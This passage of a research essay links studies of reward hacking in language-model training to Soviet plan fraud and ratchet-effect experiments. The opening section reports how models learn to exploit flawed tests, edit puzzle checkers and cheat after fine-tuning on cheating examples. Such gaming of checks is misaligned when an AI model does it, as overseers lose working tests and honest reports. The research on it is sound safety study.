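In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected the largest set of runs. They trained models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems 325 times, with two kinds of loophole, and varied the number of answers per prompt, the learning rate and the order of the problems. They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half the answers were hacks.

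Generating more answers per prompt could make the onset come earlier. Deng and colleagues usually used 16 prompts per step, so going from 16 answers per prompt to 64 increased the sample from 256 answers per step to 1,024. The table of waiting times predicts this effect because the number of attempts matters, and counting steps measures that number only if every step contains equally many attempts. Steps can also differ in how much they change the model. Of the eight training recipes for the larger model in their main test, one had less than half the learning rate of the rest, and its runs appear never to have reached the onset.

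Training on the same problems in a different order also changed when hacking began. Putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when few honest solutions are available to compete with a trick. With four orders they designed to delay hacking, it began 96.6% later on average than with four more ordinary ones.

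Prime Intellect's results also suggest that a loophole spreads more slowly when the model can still earn more reward by improving at the task. The hidden word reached half of all answers after 38 steps when the visible task was nearly impossible, 47 when the model did it perfectly from the start, and 77 when there was still room to improve. In the first two cases, all answers earned about the same reward for the task, so only the hidden word affected which ones the algorithm reinforced.

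Prime Intellect found that words that were more common at first took over sooner, but Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took longer. A higher starting rate should speed things up if all else is equal, but models with different starting rates also differ in how often they solve the problems and how quickly they change, which helps explain the apparent disagreement.

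Some of the variation is due to chance. Deng and colleagues randomly split ten runs of each recipe into two groups of five and compared the median onsets. Across the eight recipes, the two medians differed by 24% on average. A simulator they fitted to ten runs of the smaller model predicted the median onset with an average error of only 11%, no doubt partly because it could repeat each recipe 100 times with very little compute.

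### What the model already knows

Prior knowledge can make a model start hacking much sooner, or make it do almost nothing but hack in a run that would otherwise have had no hacking. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could also edit the puzzle or the program that checked its answer. When they trained eight ordinary models by reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

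Before starting reinforcement learning, the researchers then trained the models that had not hacked to imitate about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. In about 1.2% of these solutions, o4-mini had cheated without being asked to. The models' hacking rates were still close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but most of the models started to hack within 100 steps. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, reached peak hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in a final test. Another 8-billion-parameter model never started to hack, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

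Two further experiments make it likely that the cheating examples were the cause. Khalifa and colleagues retrained one of the worst-affected models without those examples, keeping everything else the same, and hacking stayed near zero throughout. They also trained three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. The models with 5% were the slowest to start hacking. One model reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three percentages, so the percentage affected only how soon it got there. The other two also ended with less hacking at 5%.

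A model can know about a loophole without being inclined to use it. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using openly available models to reproduce an experiment Anthropic published in 2025. They trained four models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts describing loopholes in programming tests. The models then mentioned these loopholes in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% before training, but hardly ever used the loopholes without encouragement.

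During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models reliably learned to hack from what the documents had taught them, but both GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had already trained extensively as assistants, did not. When Golechha and colleagues also described the loopholes in the prompt, all four models learned to hack, even though the prompt told them not to. Apparently, the GPT-OSS models had learned the tricks from the documents, but the documents alone hadn't led them to try the tricks often enough for training to reinforce them.

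A model can also keep what it learned earlier in the same run. After about 180 steps, Beigi and colleagues copied their model and continued training it on the complete tests, so that hacking was no longer rewarded. The hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%. After 80 steps of this, they restored the flawed tests, and within 22 steps a quarter of the answers were hacks again, compared with 164 steps the first time. The faster return may partly reflect a higher starting rate, since 3% of answers were still hacks. This effect is hard to separate from retained learning, because a model that retains a trick will usually also use it more often.

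A model can learn a good deal about hacking while it still rarely hacks, and this one did so during the first 164 steps. At regular intervals, Beigi and colleagues showed it a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it exploited them. The model learned to answer these questions well about 40 steps before hacking took hold. Among versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that did worst on the questions were hacking 5% of the time twenty steps later, compared with 37% for those that did best.

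### What the size of the reward adds

None of these experiments multiplied every reward by a constant and compared the runs at the same step. Doing so would probably do little to shorten the initial search, because a reward can reinforce a trick only after the model has tried it. Once the trick appears, GRPO cancels any factor common to all rewards.

Khalifa and colleagues reduced hacking by giving hacks a smaller reward than honest solutions. Honest solutions received 1, failures received 0, and hacks received 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25. Even the smallest reduction, to 0.75, kept the hacking rate below 20% in a model whose rate otherwise exceeded 96%, and larger reductions lowered it further.

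GRPO helps explain why such a small difference was enough. If half the answers in a group are honest and half are hacks, rewards of 1 and 0.75 become scores of +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 1 and 0.25. The size of the reduction matters only in groups that contain honest solutions, hacks and failures together. In a group with only hacks and failures, the hacks still score best, however small their reward. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking of rewards matters a great deal, but it provides little evidence about higher stakes overall. Prime Intellect's environment has a setting for the weight of the hidden reward, which would allow a similar test, but its published experiments only switched that reward on or off.

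Golechha and colleagues ran the closest test of overall pressure, leaving the reward unchanged and varying the KL penalty coefficient from 0 to 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, hacking developed faster when the penalty was lower. The balance between reward and penalty may therefore affect how quickly hacking spreads, as well as how far a model eventually moves. However, the result comes from a small number of runs, and hacking rates didn't always rise smoothly. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to nearly zero before the model learned to hack a second time, which the researchers can't explain.

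## Soviet output plans, 1930s to 1980s

The Soviet Union ran its factories and farms by output targets for about 60 years. Managers could spend a whole career under much the same measure, so if gaming grows mainly with the time people have to learn, it had decades to grow.

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, set priorities, and planners turned them into quotas for ministries and regions. Ministries and local authorities divided the quotas among enterprises. An industrial quota was usually a value in roubles at fixed prices, while a quota for food or timber was a weight or volume. Reported output was the proxy for true performance, which was the supply of goods that people and other enterprises could use.

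A director's income depended heavily on reaching 100% of the plan. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, cites figures that the economist Joseph Berliner published in 1957. A director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of his basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200%. His management team shared the bonuses, so they had a reason to help him. A director who failed repeatedly risked a reprimand, a transfer or lasting damage to his career.

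Planners used each year's output as a starting point for the next year's target. If an enterprise with a target of 100 produced 110, they might add 40% of the excess (an invented figure) and raise the next target to 104, before any general increase.

### Held-back output, poor quality and false reports

Managers who expected planners to raise targets after overfulfilment avoided exceeding the plan by much. Nove (1958) wrote in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". This restraint is an example of the ratchet effect, which is not gaming in the strict sense.

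Enterprises gamed output targets by neglecting quality, and the type of neglect depended on the unit of measurement. Targets in tonnes rewarded heavy goods and penalized saving material, and targets in roubles rewarded expensive materials. Transport enterprises with targets in tonne-kilometres had a reason to carry heavy loads over long distances. Bevan and Hood, citing Berliner's later work, describe poor quality as a problem that lasted from Stalin to Gorbachev.

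A housing programme in Cheliabinsk is an extreme example from Harrison's archival research. Builders finished more than half of the 1960 plan in December. In the last days of the year, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as complete, although they lacked floors, plaster, heating or water, and some had no roofs. Housing added in 1958 had already needed 16 million roubles of repairs, and housing added in 1959 had needed another 11 million. The city executive had also illegally cut its own construction plan for 1959, failed to complete even the reduced plan properly, and shared out a million-rouble bonus for fulfilling it.

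Managers also reported goods that did not exist. Russians called these additions *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Berliner's informants told him that managers rarely risked inventing a figure outright, but often "prolonged the day" by counting the next month's first output towards the current month.

In 1943, tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk reported its monthly plans complete before it had finished them. On 31 August it claimed 100% of its August plan, which it did not finish until 15 September. As a result, it still had 44% of the September plan to produce at the end of that month. The regional party secretary told the director to catch up by 5 October. The factory claimed 100.3% of the September plan on 2 October but did not finish it until 15 October. The deception probably came to light because the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers, who knew the prize was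 undeserved, began to grumble.

### Why a bigger bonus does not remove the ratchet

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a manager who weighs a bonus now against harder targets later. In a simple version, the manager receives b for each unit above the target and loses b for each unit below it. Each year, planners change the target by a preset amount, then add a share λ of the latest excess or subtract the same share of the shortfall. The manager discounts future income at an interest rate r.

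Suppose he produces one extra unit this year and leaves his later output unchanged. He earns b now, and next year's target is λ higher. His excess next year is therefore λ smaller than it would have been, so planners add λ² less at the following revision. Two years from now, the target is higher by only λ − λ² = λ(1 − λ). After k years, it is higher by λ(1 − λ)ᵏ⁻¹. The discounted value of all the lost bonuses is

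b[λ/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + …] = bλ/(r + λ)

Subtracting this from b gives the net reward for the extra unit:

b − bλ/(r + λ) = b·r/(r + λ)

With b = 1, r = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, the net reward is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

| Years after the extra unit | Rise in target, and bonus lost | Discounted value of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
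| All later years | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Without discounting, the losses would add up to the whole bonus, so the manager gains only because he gets the money sooner.

The share he loses, λ/(r + λ), does not depend on b, so if the bonus doubles from 1 to 2, the net reward rises to 0.4 and he still loses 80%. He does produce more, because he keeps adding units until the effort of the next one exceeds the net reward. Suppose the first extra unit takes effort worth 0.1, the second 0.2 and so on. With a bonus of 1, he produces 10 extra units without the ratchet and 2 with it. With a bonus of 2, he produces 20 without the ratchet and 4 with it.

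A manager who expects to move soon cares less about future targets, which has the same effect as a higher interest rate. At r = 0.4, he would keep half of the bonus instead of a fifth.

The manager in Weitzman's model knows the bonus and the target rule from the start, so he holds back output from the first year, and to the same degree every year unless the bonus, the rule or his interest rate changes. The model therefore explains a constant distortion through foresight, without any learning. Real managers may have needed a few years to work out how planners revised targets, but the model does not include this.

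The model also takes the target rule as given. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, object that planners usually did not commit to any rule. In their two-period model, planners use the first period's output to judge how productive an enterprise is, then set new terms. A productive enterprise can therefore gain by looking unproductive. Planners may pay a bigger bonus per unit in the first period than they would if there were no second one, because the bigger bonus can induce productive enterprises to reveal how productive they are.

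### Did planners really ratchet?

The theory assumes that good results led to higher targets. In 1980, the economist David Granick claimed to have shown statistically that Soviet planners did not raise targets in response to higher performance. Michael Keren replied in *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* (1982) that the Soviet sources behind Granick's claim showed the opposite. He also presented East German data showing that planners adjusted targets after the fact, partly in response to performance.

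The East German data support a link between performance and targets, but they come from outside the Soviet Union, and relaxing a target for a struggling enterprise is different from punishing success. Managers' reactions are also hard to measure. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study using surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, shows that earlier tests can find an effect where there is none.

Harrison's fraud cases offer indirect evidence that Soviet managers expected a ratchet. A manager who invented a figure could have claimed any amount, and overfulfilment earned generous rewards. Yet in the 16 cases where the claimed figure is known, the lowest was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%. In Harrison's view, Weitzman's theory predicts this. Managers may also have chosen modest figures to attract less suspicion.

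Even where planners did ratchet targets, managers did not always have a reason to hold back output. Keren, Miller and Thornton (1983), in *The Ratchet*, analysed the standard Soviet bonus scheme and found that the ratchet usually, but not always, kept output below capacity. Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987), in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, describe such a scheme as a fixed bonus for reaching the target plus a reward for exceeding it. They also found that managers understate capacity only under certain conditions.

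Both outcomes can arise in an example with invented numbers. A manager gets 30 for reaching the target and 1 for each unit above it. This year's target is 100 and his capacity is 110. Next year's target will rise by 8 plus half of this year's excess. He cares equally about both years and ignores any later ones.

| Capacity next year | Output this year | Next year's target | Bonus this year | Bonus next year | Total |
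|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 104 | 110 | 34 | 30 | 64 |
| 110 | 110 | 113 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 116 | 104 | 110 | 34 | 36 | 70 |
| 116 | 110 | 113 | 40 | 33 | 73 |

If capacity stays at 110, producing 110 this year would put next year's target out of reach, so the manager produces 104, much like Nove's wise director. If capacity will grow to 116, he can meet next year's target whether he produces 104 or 110 now, so he does better by producing 110.

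### The 1971 bonus reform

In 1971, the government introduced a new bonus formula to get enterprises to volunteer ambitious plans. Under the formula, as Weitzman describes it in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), planners gave the enterprise a tentative target and bonus. The enterprise then chose its own target, and its planned bonus rose by β for each unit it added to the tentative target. At the end of the year, it gained α for each unit above its chosen target or lost γ for each unit below it. Official standards set α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above β.

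Suppose the tentative target is 100 with a bonus of 50, α is 0.7, β is 1 and γ is 1.3. The enterprise knows it can produce 110.

| Target chosen | Planned bonus | Adjustment for actual output | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | +7 | 57 |
| 110 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 115 | 65 | −6.5 | 58.5 |

The enterprise earns the most by setting an honest target. If output is uncertain, it should choose a target that it will meet with probability (γ − β)/(γ − α), which is 50% here. Only the relative sizes of α, β and γ affect that choice, so multiplying all three by ten would not change it.

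The reform was also meant to weaken the ratchet. Planners were supposed to fix each year's tentative targets and coefficients at the start of a five-year plan and not change them, so a good year would affect targets only after a long delay. Weitzman expected this to make the ratchet much less severe but not remove it, because planners would still look at recent results when they prepared the next plan.

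Even in 1976, Weitzman had doubts about how officials were applying the bonus formula. It was compulsory, but some enterprises had trouble understanding it or putting it into practice. Planners seemed unsure how strictly to follow it after unforeseen events. In the past, authorities had also altered incentive schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises, which weakens incentives if done systematically. Weitzman found no sign that planners had seriously analysed how large the formula's coefficients should be, and he withheld final judgement until there was more evidence from practice.

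Even if the formula had been applied perfectly, it would not have prevented false reporting, because managers were paid for the output they reported. A manager could promise 110, produce 100 and claim 110. Studies in the 1980s that drew on interviews with emigrants still found that small-scale false reporting was widespread. In 1989, a Soviet statistical official described *pripiski* (false reporting) as a system that had survived decades of monitoring.

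### Did gaming grow over the decades?

Harrison thinks managers probably learned to falsify results soon after the planning system took shape at the end of the 1920s. He cites party investigations of a fish trust in 1934 and of falsified pig-iron analyses in 1937. The word *pripiski* already appears in the files from those years.

Besides *pripiski*, producers gamed early output plans by getting inflated plan prices for new products, which raised the rouble value of their output. *Prices, planners, and producers* examines this practice in Soviet industry from 1928 to 1950, when planners valued output at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27". The government abolished these prices in 1950 but soon brought the system back with a new base year.

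It is harder to establish whether gaming kept growing after the 1930s. Western economists needed to know this to estimate Soviet growth, and Nove proposed in 1956 that managers cheated about equally from year to year. If reports always overstate output by 10%, a rise from 100 to 105 is reported as 110 to 115.5, which is still 5%. If the overstatement grows from 10% to 12%, the same rise is reported as 6.9%. Other economists doubted Nove's assumption, mainly because harder plans might lead managers to lie more, but they had no data to test it.

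Harrison's party records allow a partial test. They contain 88 cases of plan fraud between 1943 and 1962 that investigators considered proven. The number of cases peaked during the war, again in 1952, and most sharply in 1960, and fell to zero or close to it after each peak.

Harrison argues that these peaks reflect more fraud rather than more vigilance, because the average loss per case rose by more than 10% for each additional case in a year, whereas a crackdown should bring in more small cases. The party's investigators also apologized in 1961 for neglecting warnings about false reports in agriculture. His argument is plausible but not conclusive for the last peak, because he dates cases by when the fraud happened. Investigators who became more alert after a national scandal in early 1961 could have added large cases to the count for 1960.

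The methods changed as well, which looks more like learning.

| Method | Cases | Share in agriculture | When it features in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing from the next period's output | 21 | 0% | Nearly all cases in 1943–44 |
| Using hidden reserves | 5 | 20% | From 1947–52 |
| Simple fraud, such as passing off unfinished goods | 15 | 20% | From 1947–52 |
| Joint schemes between sellers and buyers | 23 | 96% | First in 1947–52, widespread in 1957–61 |
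| Unclassified | 31 | 19% | Throughout, more common in 1957–61 |

(Some cases involved more than one method.)

In one joint scheme, in the Ukrainian district of Ovruch in 1960, the state purchasing office gave farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes and paid them 680,000 roubles, on the understanding that they would deliver in spring. The farms never delivered the potatoes and instead bought them back on paper at the retail price, for 1.4 million roubles. Both sides officially met their plans, but the farms lost 720,000 roubles and eastern Ukraine did not get the potatoes.

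Such schemes needed more people and more coordination than borrowing a fortnight's output, so managers and officials may have developed them through experience. But almost all of these schemes were in agriculture, and none of the borrowing was. The change in methods could therefore mean that fraud moved from wartime factories to the farms that were under pressure in the late 1950s, without anyone becoming better at it.

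The falls between the peaks are also hard to explain by learning alone, since managers would not have forgotten how to cheat. Harrison suggests that managers copied one another, and that unusually steady growth in the 1950s may have made them less afraid that a sudden shortage would expose them. Fraud spread so widely that shortages became obvious.

The records track changes in the fraud that reached Moscow, which amounted to fewer than five cases a year in a country with tens of thousands of enterprises. They do not measure the proxy-true gap, which no audit tracked over time. Harrison says that the amount of fraud in the 1930s cannot be compared with that in the 1950s, and that there are no comparable data after 1962. He considers fraud an unlikely source of bias in long-run growth rates, though it may have distorted the figures for particular years. His judgement is closer to Nove's view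 than to the view that gaming grew steadily, but it rests on small and selective records.

### Weaker punishment after Stalin

Soviet managers gained experience throughout the period but had less to fear after Stalin's death in 1953. Bevan and Hood note that in the later Soviet Union even summary dismissal of a manager had become difficult. The period therefore appears to provide a good test of whether learning time or stakes matter more, since gaming should have grown if experience drove it and shrunk if fear of missing the plan did.

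The test is less clear than it seems because managers could be punished both for missing the plan, which made lying more attractive, and for lying, which made it less attractive. If both punishments became milder, gaming could have grown because lying was safer, without managers having learned anything.

Penalties for fraud did not fall steadily either. A secret decree in July 1946 led to 160 trials by the following June. Courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted in the first four months. They sent most of them to prison and sentenced four to death. By June 1947, Russia's justice minister reported that no new case involved an offence committed after the decree. If the campaign deterred fraud, the effect was brief, since party investigators recorded another peak in 1952.

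Outside such campaigns, the authorities were lenient even under Stalin. About four-fifths of the party investigations between 1943 and 1962 ended in a transfer or a lesser penalty, and investigators considered prosecution in only one case in seven. In 1961, a new decree allowed up to three years in prison for false accounting.

The largest peak, in 1960, came seven years after Stalin's death, which counts against fear of punishment as the main cause of gaming. But officials were still under pressure. In December 1958, Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, launched a campaign to match American meat consumption by 1965, which required deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. The party leader of Riazan province, Aleksei Larionov, built his career on promising huge increases, and other regions followed.

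Farms in Riazan slaughtered livestock on a massive scale, including horses. Officials counted some meat deliveries several times as the meat circulated between provinces, and counted future deliveries as already made. By October 1960, the province's collective farms had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and debts of 350 million, and on many farms unpaid workers stopped coming to work. The scandal became public in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself.

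This is the closest the Soviet evidence comes to the rise and fall in true performance seen in training runs. Slaughtering more animals can raise meat production at first, but it leaves fewer animals for later production. Published figures for national meat production were slightly lower in 1960 and 1961 than in 1959, though Harrison doubts that officials removed every false claim from the published data. The collapse took about two years and followed a sudden increase in targets, when the planning system was already three decades old.

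Gaming did not prevent true performance from rising over the longer term. Harrison and Kim (2006), in *Plans, Prices, and Corruption*, try to explain why the Soviet economy grew rapidly despite high levels of corruption, and argue that how people used their corrupt income also mattered. Output still grew in the 1970s, though more slowly, and the slowdown could have had many causes besides gaming.

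## The ratchet effect in laboratory and field studies

Soviet records do not show how much output managers held back, because nobody outside an enterprise knew how much it could have produced. Private firms pose the same problem, so much of the older evidence is workers' stories. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, quote one from a 1931 study by the industrial sociologist Stanley Mathewson. Workers on piece rates in an American tyre plant had pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, and management immediately cut the rate. The workers concluded that the company would pay at most $7 for the job, and from then on were careful not to produce more.

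In an experiment, researchers decide what each participant can produce, how often the situation repeats and how much money is at stake, so they can vary experience and stakes separately. Participants have to work out that holding back output earns them more, and researchers can measure how long this takes and whether more money makes them quicker.

### Chinese students and managers

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, varied stakes and experience in a game based on a planned economy. One participant plays a firm and another plays a planner. The firm learns whether its productivity is high or low and chooses an output level. The planner sees the output but not the productivity, then sets an easy or a tough target for the firm.

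A productive firm earns the most in the short run by producing a lot, but high output reveals its productivity, and the planner will probably respond with a tough target. If the firm instead produces as little as an unproductive firm would, the planner can't tell the two apart and has reason to set an easy target. Economists call this pooling. The game has three pooling equilibria, at output levels one, two and three. In each, both types of firm choose the same output, and nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone. Theory therefore predicts that productive firms will imitate unproductive ones, but it doesn't predict which of the three output levels they will choose.

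The experiment described by Fréchette (2014) in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations* had 10 sessions with students and 12 with managers from the Chinese textile industry. Participants played 36 games and switched roles after every six, so each was a firm in 18 games. Some students played for standard pay and others for high pay, while all the managers played for high pay. Pooling at level two was worth an average of 30 yuan per game at standard pay and 150 yuan at high pay, at a time when an associate professor earned 1,200 yuan a month. Some sessions used neutral wording, and others used terms such as easy and tough contracts and high-productivity firms.

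At first, most productive firms chose the output that would have suited them best if the planner had already known their productivity. This was short-sighted, because planners set easier targets after outputs of one to three than after higher ones. Over the 36 games, a growing share of productive firms held back output to match less productive firms, and play moved towards an output of two. Even in the last 12 games, a sizeable share of productive firms still did not hold back.

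Paying students five times as much made them play more strategically at the start, but made no difference by the end. Multiplying every payoff by five doesn't change which choice earns the most, so somebody who fully understood the game would have little reason to play it differently. The extra money may have made students think harder about how the planner would react before they had seen it happen. Once they had played for a while, they could learn this from experience. The result is evidence only about larger payments, since nobody in the game could lose a job or go to prison.

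Despite their experience with real targets, managers generally did not hold back in the first game, and their play developed much like the students'. Their experience mattered mainly when the instructions used realistic wording. Managers playing firms then held back more than managers who read neutral instructions, but only in the later games. The wording had no effect on students playing firms.

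Realistic wording also led managers playing planners to distinguish more sharply between high and low outputs, so a productive firm lost more by revealing that it was productive. Some of the extra holding back may therefore have been a reaction to stricter planners, rather than a result of the wording reminding managers of tactics they already knew.

Fréchette also describes a 1985 experiment that suggests why experience may not carry over to a laboratory. Nine experienced wool buyers and nine students bid in a series of auctions in which the price fell sharply each time. The students earned much more. Real lots of wool differ in quality, so the buyers were used to ignoring price differences within a day, and seven of the nine said they had not noticed the pattern. In nine of the 13 studies Fréchette reviewed, professionals and students responded similarly to incentives. Where they differed,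 the professionals were more often further from the theoretical prediction than closer to it.

### A simpler game, with and without competition

Participants can only learn to hold back if high output has visible consequences. In a 1998 experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri, most of the productive participants revealed how productive they were in the first period, and the experiment found little sign of a ratchet effect. Charness and colleagues suggest that the game was too complex and abstract. They also note that the participants in charge often didn't use what they had learned about productive partners, which would have given those partners little reason to start holding back.

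Charness and colleagues therefore designed a much simpler game, which they ran with 159 participants in France. A worker rents a campus food stand from a firm. One worker in three is talented, and computer programs play the others. The rent is 15 for the first week. The firm then sees whether the worker's output was high or low, and sets the rent at 30 or 66 for the next two weeks.

An untalented worker would refuse to pay a rent of 66. If the firm can't tell who is talented, charging 66 brings in that amount a third of the time, or 22 on average, so it does better to charge 30. If it knows the worker is talented, it should charge 66. The table shows what a talented worker earns, assuming high output in the last two weeks.

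| Output in week 1 | Earnings in week 1 | Rent for weeks 2 and 3 | Earnings in weeks 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35 | 66 | 34 | 69 |
| High | 35 | 30 | 70 | 105 |
| Low | 22.5 | 66 | 34 | 56.5 |
| Low | 22.5 | 30 | 70 | 92.5 |

A worker who chooses low output earns 12.5 less in the first week, but gains 36 later if that choice leads the firm to charge the low rent.

The participants started with five games that ended after the first week. Talented workers had no reason to hide their ability in these games, and in the sessions without competition they chose high output 93% of the time. The participants then played 20 full-length games, with a new partner each time. Talented workers now chose low output in the first week 61% of the time.

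The share of talented workers who held back grew with practice, almost entirely during the first ten games. Firms' rents showed no clear trend in these sessions, so the workers were probably learning the game rather than responding to tougher firms. The statistical evidence for this growth is fairly weak because there were only 14 talented workers. Nine of them nearly always held back, apart from some early games. Four never did, and one seemed to choose almost at random. The 61% average therefore combines people who understood the game within a few rounds and people who never did.

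At the rents firms actually charged, a talented worker could expect to earn about 88 units by producing low output in the first week and 72 by producing high output. The difference was worth about 16 cents at the experiment's exchange rate. People will evidently hold back for very little money if they can easily see why it pays. Charness and colleagues believe their participants held back sooner and more often than those in earlier experiments mainly because the design was simpler.

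They also tested what happens when workers can choose between two firms, and when firms can choose between two workers.

| Market | Talented workers choosing low output in week 1 | Firms charging 66 after high output | Firms charging 66 after low output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm per worker | 61% | 92% | 12% |
| Two firms per worker | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| Two workers per firm | 12% | 94% | 46% |

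With two firms per worker, talented workers never held back. If one firm charged 66, the worker could usually rent from the other, and at least one firm offered the low rent in 174 of 180 cases.

When each firm had two workers, holding back was a bad strategy for a different reason. After a low output, firms gave the next contract to the other worker 37% of the time, and they often charged 66 anyway. One worker accounted for 11 of the 19 cases of holding back.

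Competition therefore removed most of the ratchet effect without any change in how many games people had played. A Soviet enterprise could not switch to another planner, so its position was more like that of a worker with only one firm to work for.

### Workers who know the rule in advance

In both of these games, participants had to guess how somebody else would react to a high output. Cardella and Depew (2016) removed this uncertainty in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*. They hired people in Texas to stuff envelopes for a university alumni association for two ten-minute periods, at 20 cents per envelope. To find out what people could do, they paid 42 of them the same rate in both periods. This group averaged 34.6 envelopes in the first period and 44.7 in the second.

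Another 45 workers learned before they started that the rate would fall to 10 cents in the second period if they completed more than 29 envelopes in the first. A worker who could finish 35 envelopes in the first period and 45 in the second would earn $7.00 + $4.50 = $11.50 by working at full speed. The same worker would earn $5.80 + $9.00 = $14.80 by stopping at 29 in the first period, if the slower start did not affect the second.

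These workers held back substantially in the first period, although none of them had yet experienced a rate cut in the experiment. People who know exactly what will happen don't need to learn it by trial and error. However, holding back could benefit them in only one period, so the study can't show whether they would have become better at it.

Cardella and Depew also tried a group rule, under which everybody's rate fell if at least four of the seven workers in a group exceeded 29 envelopes. A worker who held back alone would lose pay and probably not save the rate, so it made sense to work at full speed and hope that others would stop early. Workers under this rule held back very little. Other groups, which could talk for three minutes before starting, did hold back, even though the workers sat behind screens and couldn't check whether anybody else was keeping to an agreement.

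The workers who held back in the first period were also less productive in the second, probably in part because they had practised less. A ratchet can therefore reduce people's later ability as well as their current effort. Weitzman's model of the Soviet manager does not include this effect on ability.

Cardella and Depew describe a field experiment by Charles Bellemare and Bruce Shearer at a tree-planting firm. The planters could earn a higher piece rate later if their output in a trial period was low enough, and they produced less in that period than in a control period. The comparison shows that the planters held back, but not whether they had needed time to learn to do so.

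### Salespeople with more and less experience

The best field evidence on learning comes from *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm* (Brahm and Poblete, 2018), a study of 53 salespeople at a large drinks company in Chile. On average, 55% of their pay depended on how their monthly sales of each type of product compared with a goal. Supervisors set these goals, and many raised them after a good month.

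Brahm and Poblete used 25 months of records to estimate how much each supervisor raised a goal after it was beaten. On average, the next goal rose by 60% of the excess, so beating a goal by 10% raised the next one by about 6%. Individual supervisors ranged from 13% to 100%.

The researchers then arranged for the company to change its regional goals for wine and spirits by 15% for two months, without telling the salespeople about the experiment. In the first month, two regions had a lower goal for wine and a higher one for spirits, and two other regions had the reverse. In the second month, each pair had the opposite changes.

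Suppose both goals start at 100 litres. If the wine goal falls to 85, each litre of wine counts for 1/85 of the goal instead of 1/100, which is 18% more. If the spirits goal rises to 115, each litre of spirits counts for 13% less. Salespeople who think only about this month should sell more wine relative to spirits. But if their supervisor ratchets goals, beating the lower wine goal will make next month's wine goal harder. If the ratchet is strong enough, they do better by following the goals and selling less wine relative to spirits.

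Across all 53 salespeople, the balance between wine and spirits did not change, because two opposite reactions to the incentives cancelled out. Salespeople whose supervisors had rarely ratcheted goals shifted towards the product with the lower goal, while those whose supervisors had ratcheted strongly shifted away from it.

In their first year, salespeople acted as if this month's sales had no effect on next month's goal. The longer they had been with the company, the more they took the ratchet into account. New and experienced staff had the same pay formula, so the formula can't explain the difference.

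Learning is the obvious explanation, but high turnover among new salespeople suggests two others. New salespeople typically worked for about a year before they got a permanent contract, and their turnover was around 60% a year, compared with about 3% among permanent staff. Somebody who may soon leave has less reason to worry about future goals, just like a Soviet manager who expected a transfer. Those who ignored the ratchet may also have been more likely to leave, which would make the remaining staff look more strategic even if nobody had learned anything. Brahm and Poblete controlled for contract status, but this may not remove either effect completely. The experiment also covered only nine supervisors, who may have differed in ways other than how much they ratcheted.

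The experienced salespeople adjusted to the new goals within the two months of the experiment, but the Chinese managers needed practice before their background made a difference. One likely reason is that the salespeople only saw new numbers in a scheme they already knew, while the managers had to learn an unfamiliar game. Experience with a measure seems to help people respond early mainly when conditions are familiar.

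### Rising targets do not always discourage managers

In many field studies, researchers can't randomly change targets. They often start by checking whether targets rise after good performance, but a higher target isn't necessarily harder to reach. Suppose a sales division can sell 100 units this year and, thanks to new customers, 120 next year. If head office raises its target from 100 to 110, the new target is easier to reach, so the division has much less reason to regret its good year.

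*The Ratchet Effect* uses nine annual surveys of high-level managers and executives to measure how difficult they find their targets. Companies raised targets after good performance, as earlier studies had found, but managers rated their targets as easier after a good year. The study therefore rejects the idea that the ratchet undermined these managers' incentives.

Perceived difficulty is an imperfect test, since success may also make people more confident about the next target. The result doesn't show whether individual managers changed their behaviour as they gained experience, but it does suggest that experienced managers may have no reason to hold back if companies don't use good results against them. The drop in perceived difficulty was larger where successful managers knew more than their superiors about future performance, and where a company's long-term commitments were more credible.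 The Soviet reform of 1971 was an attempt to make that kind of commitment.

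## US job-training centres after a measure is introduced

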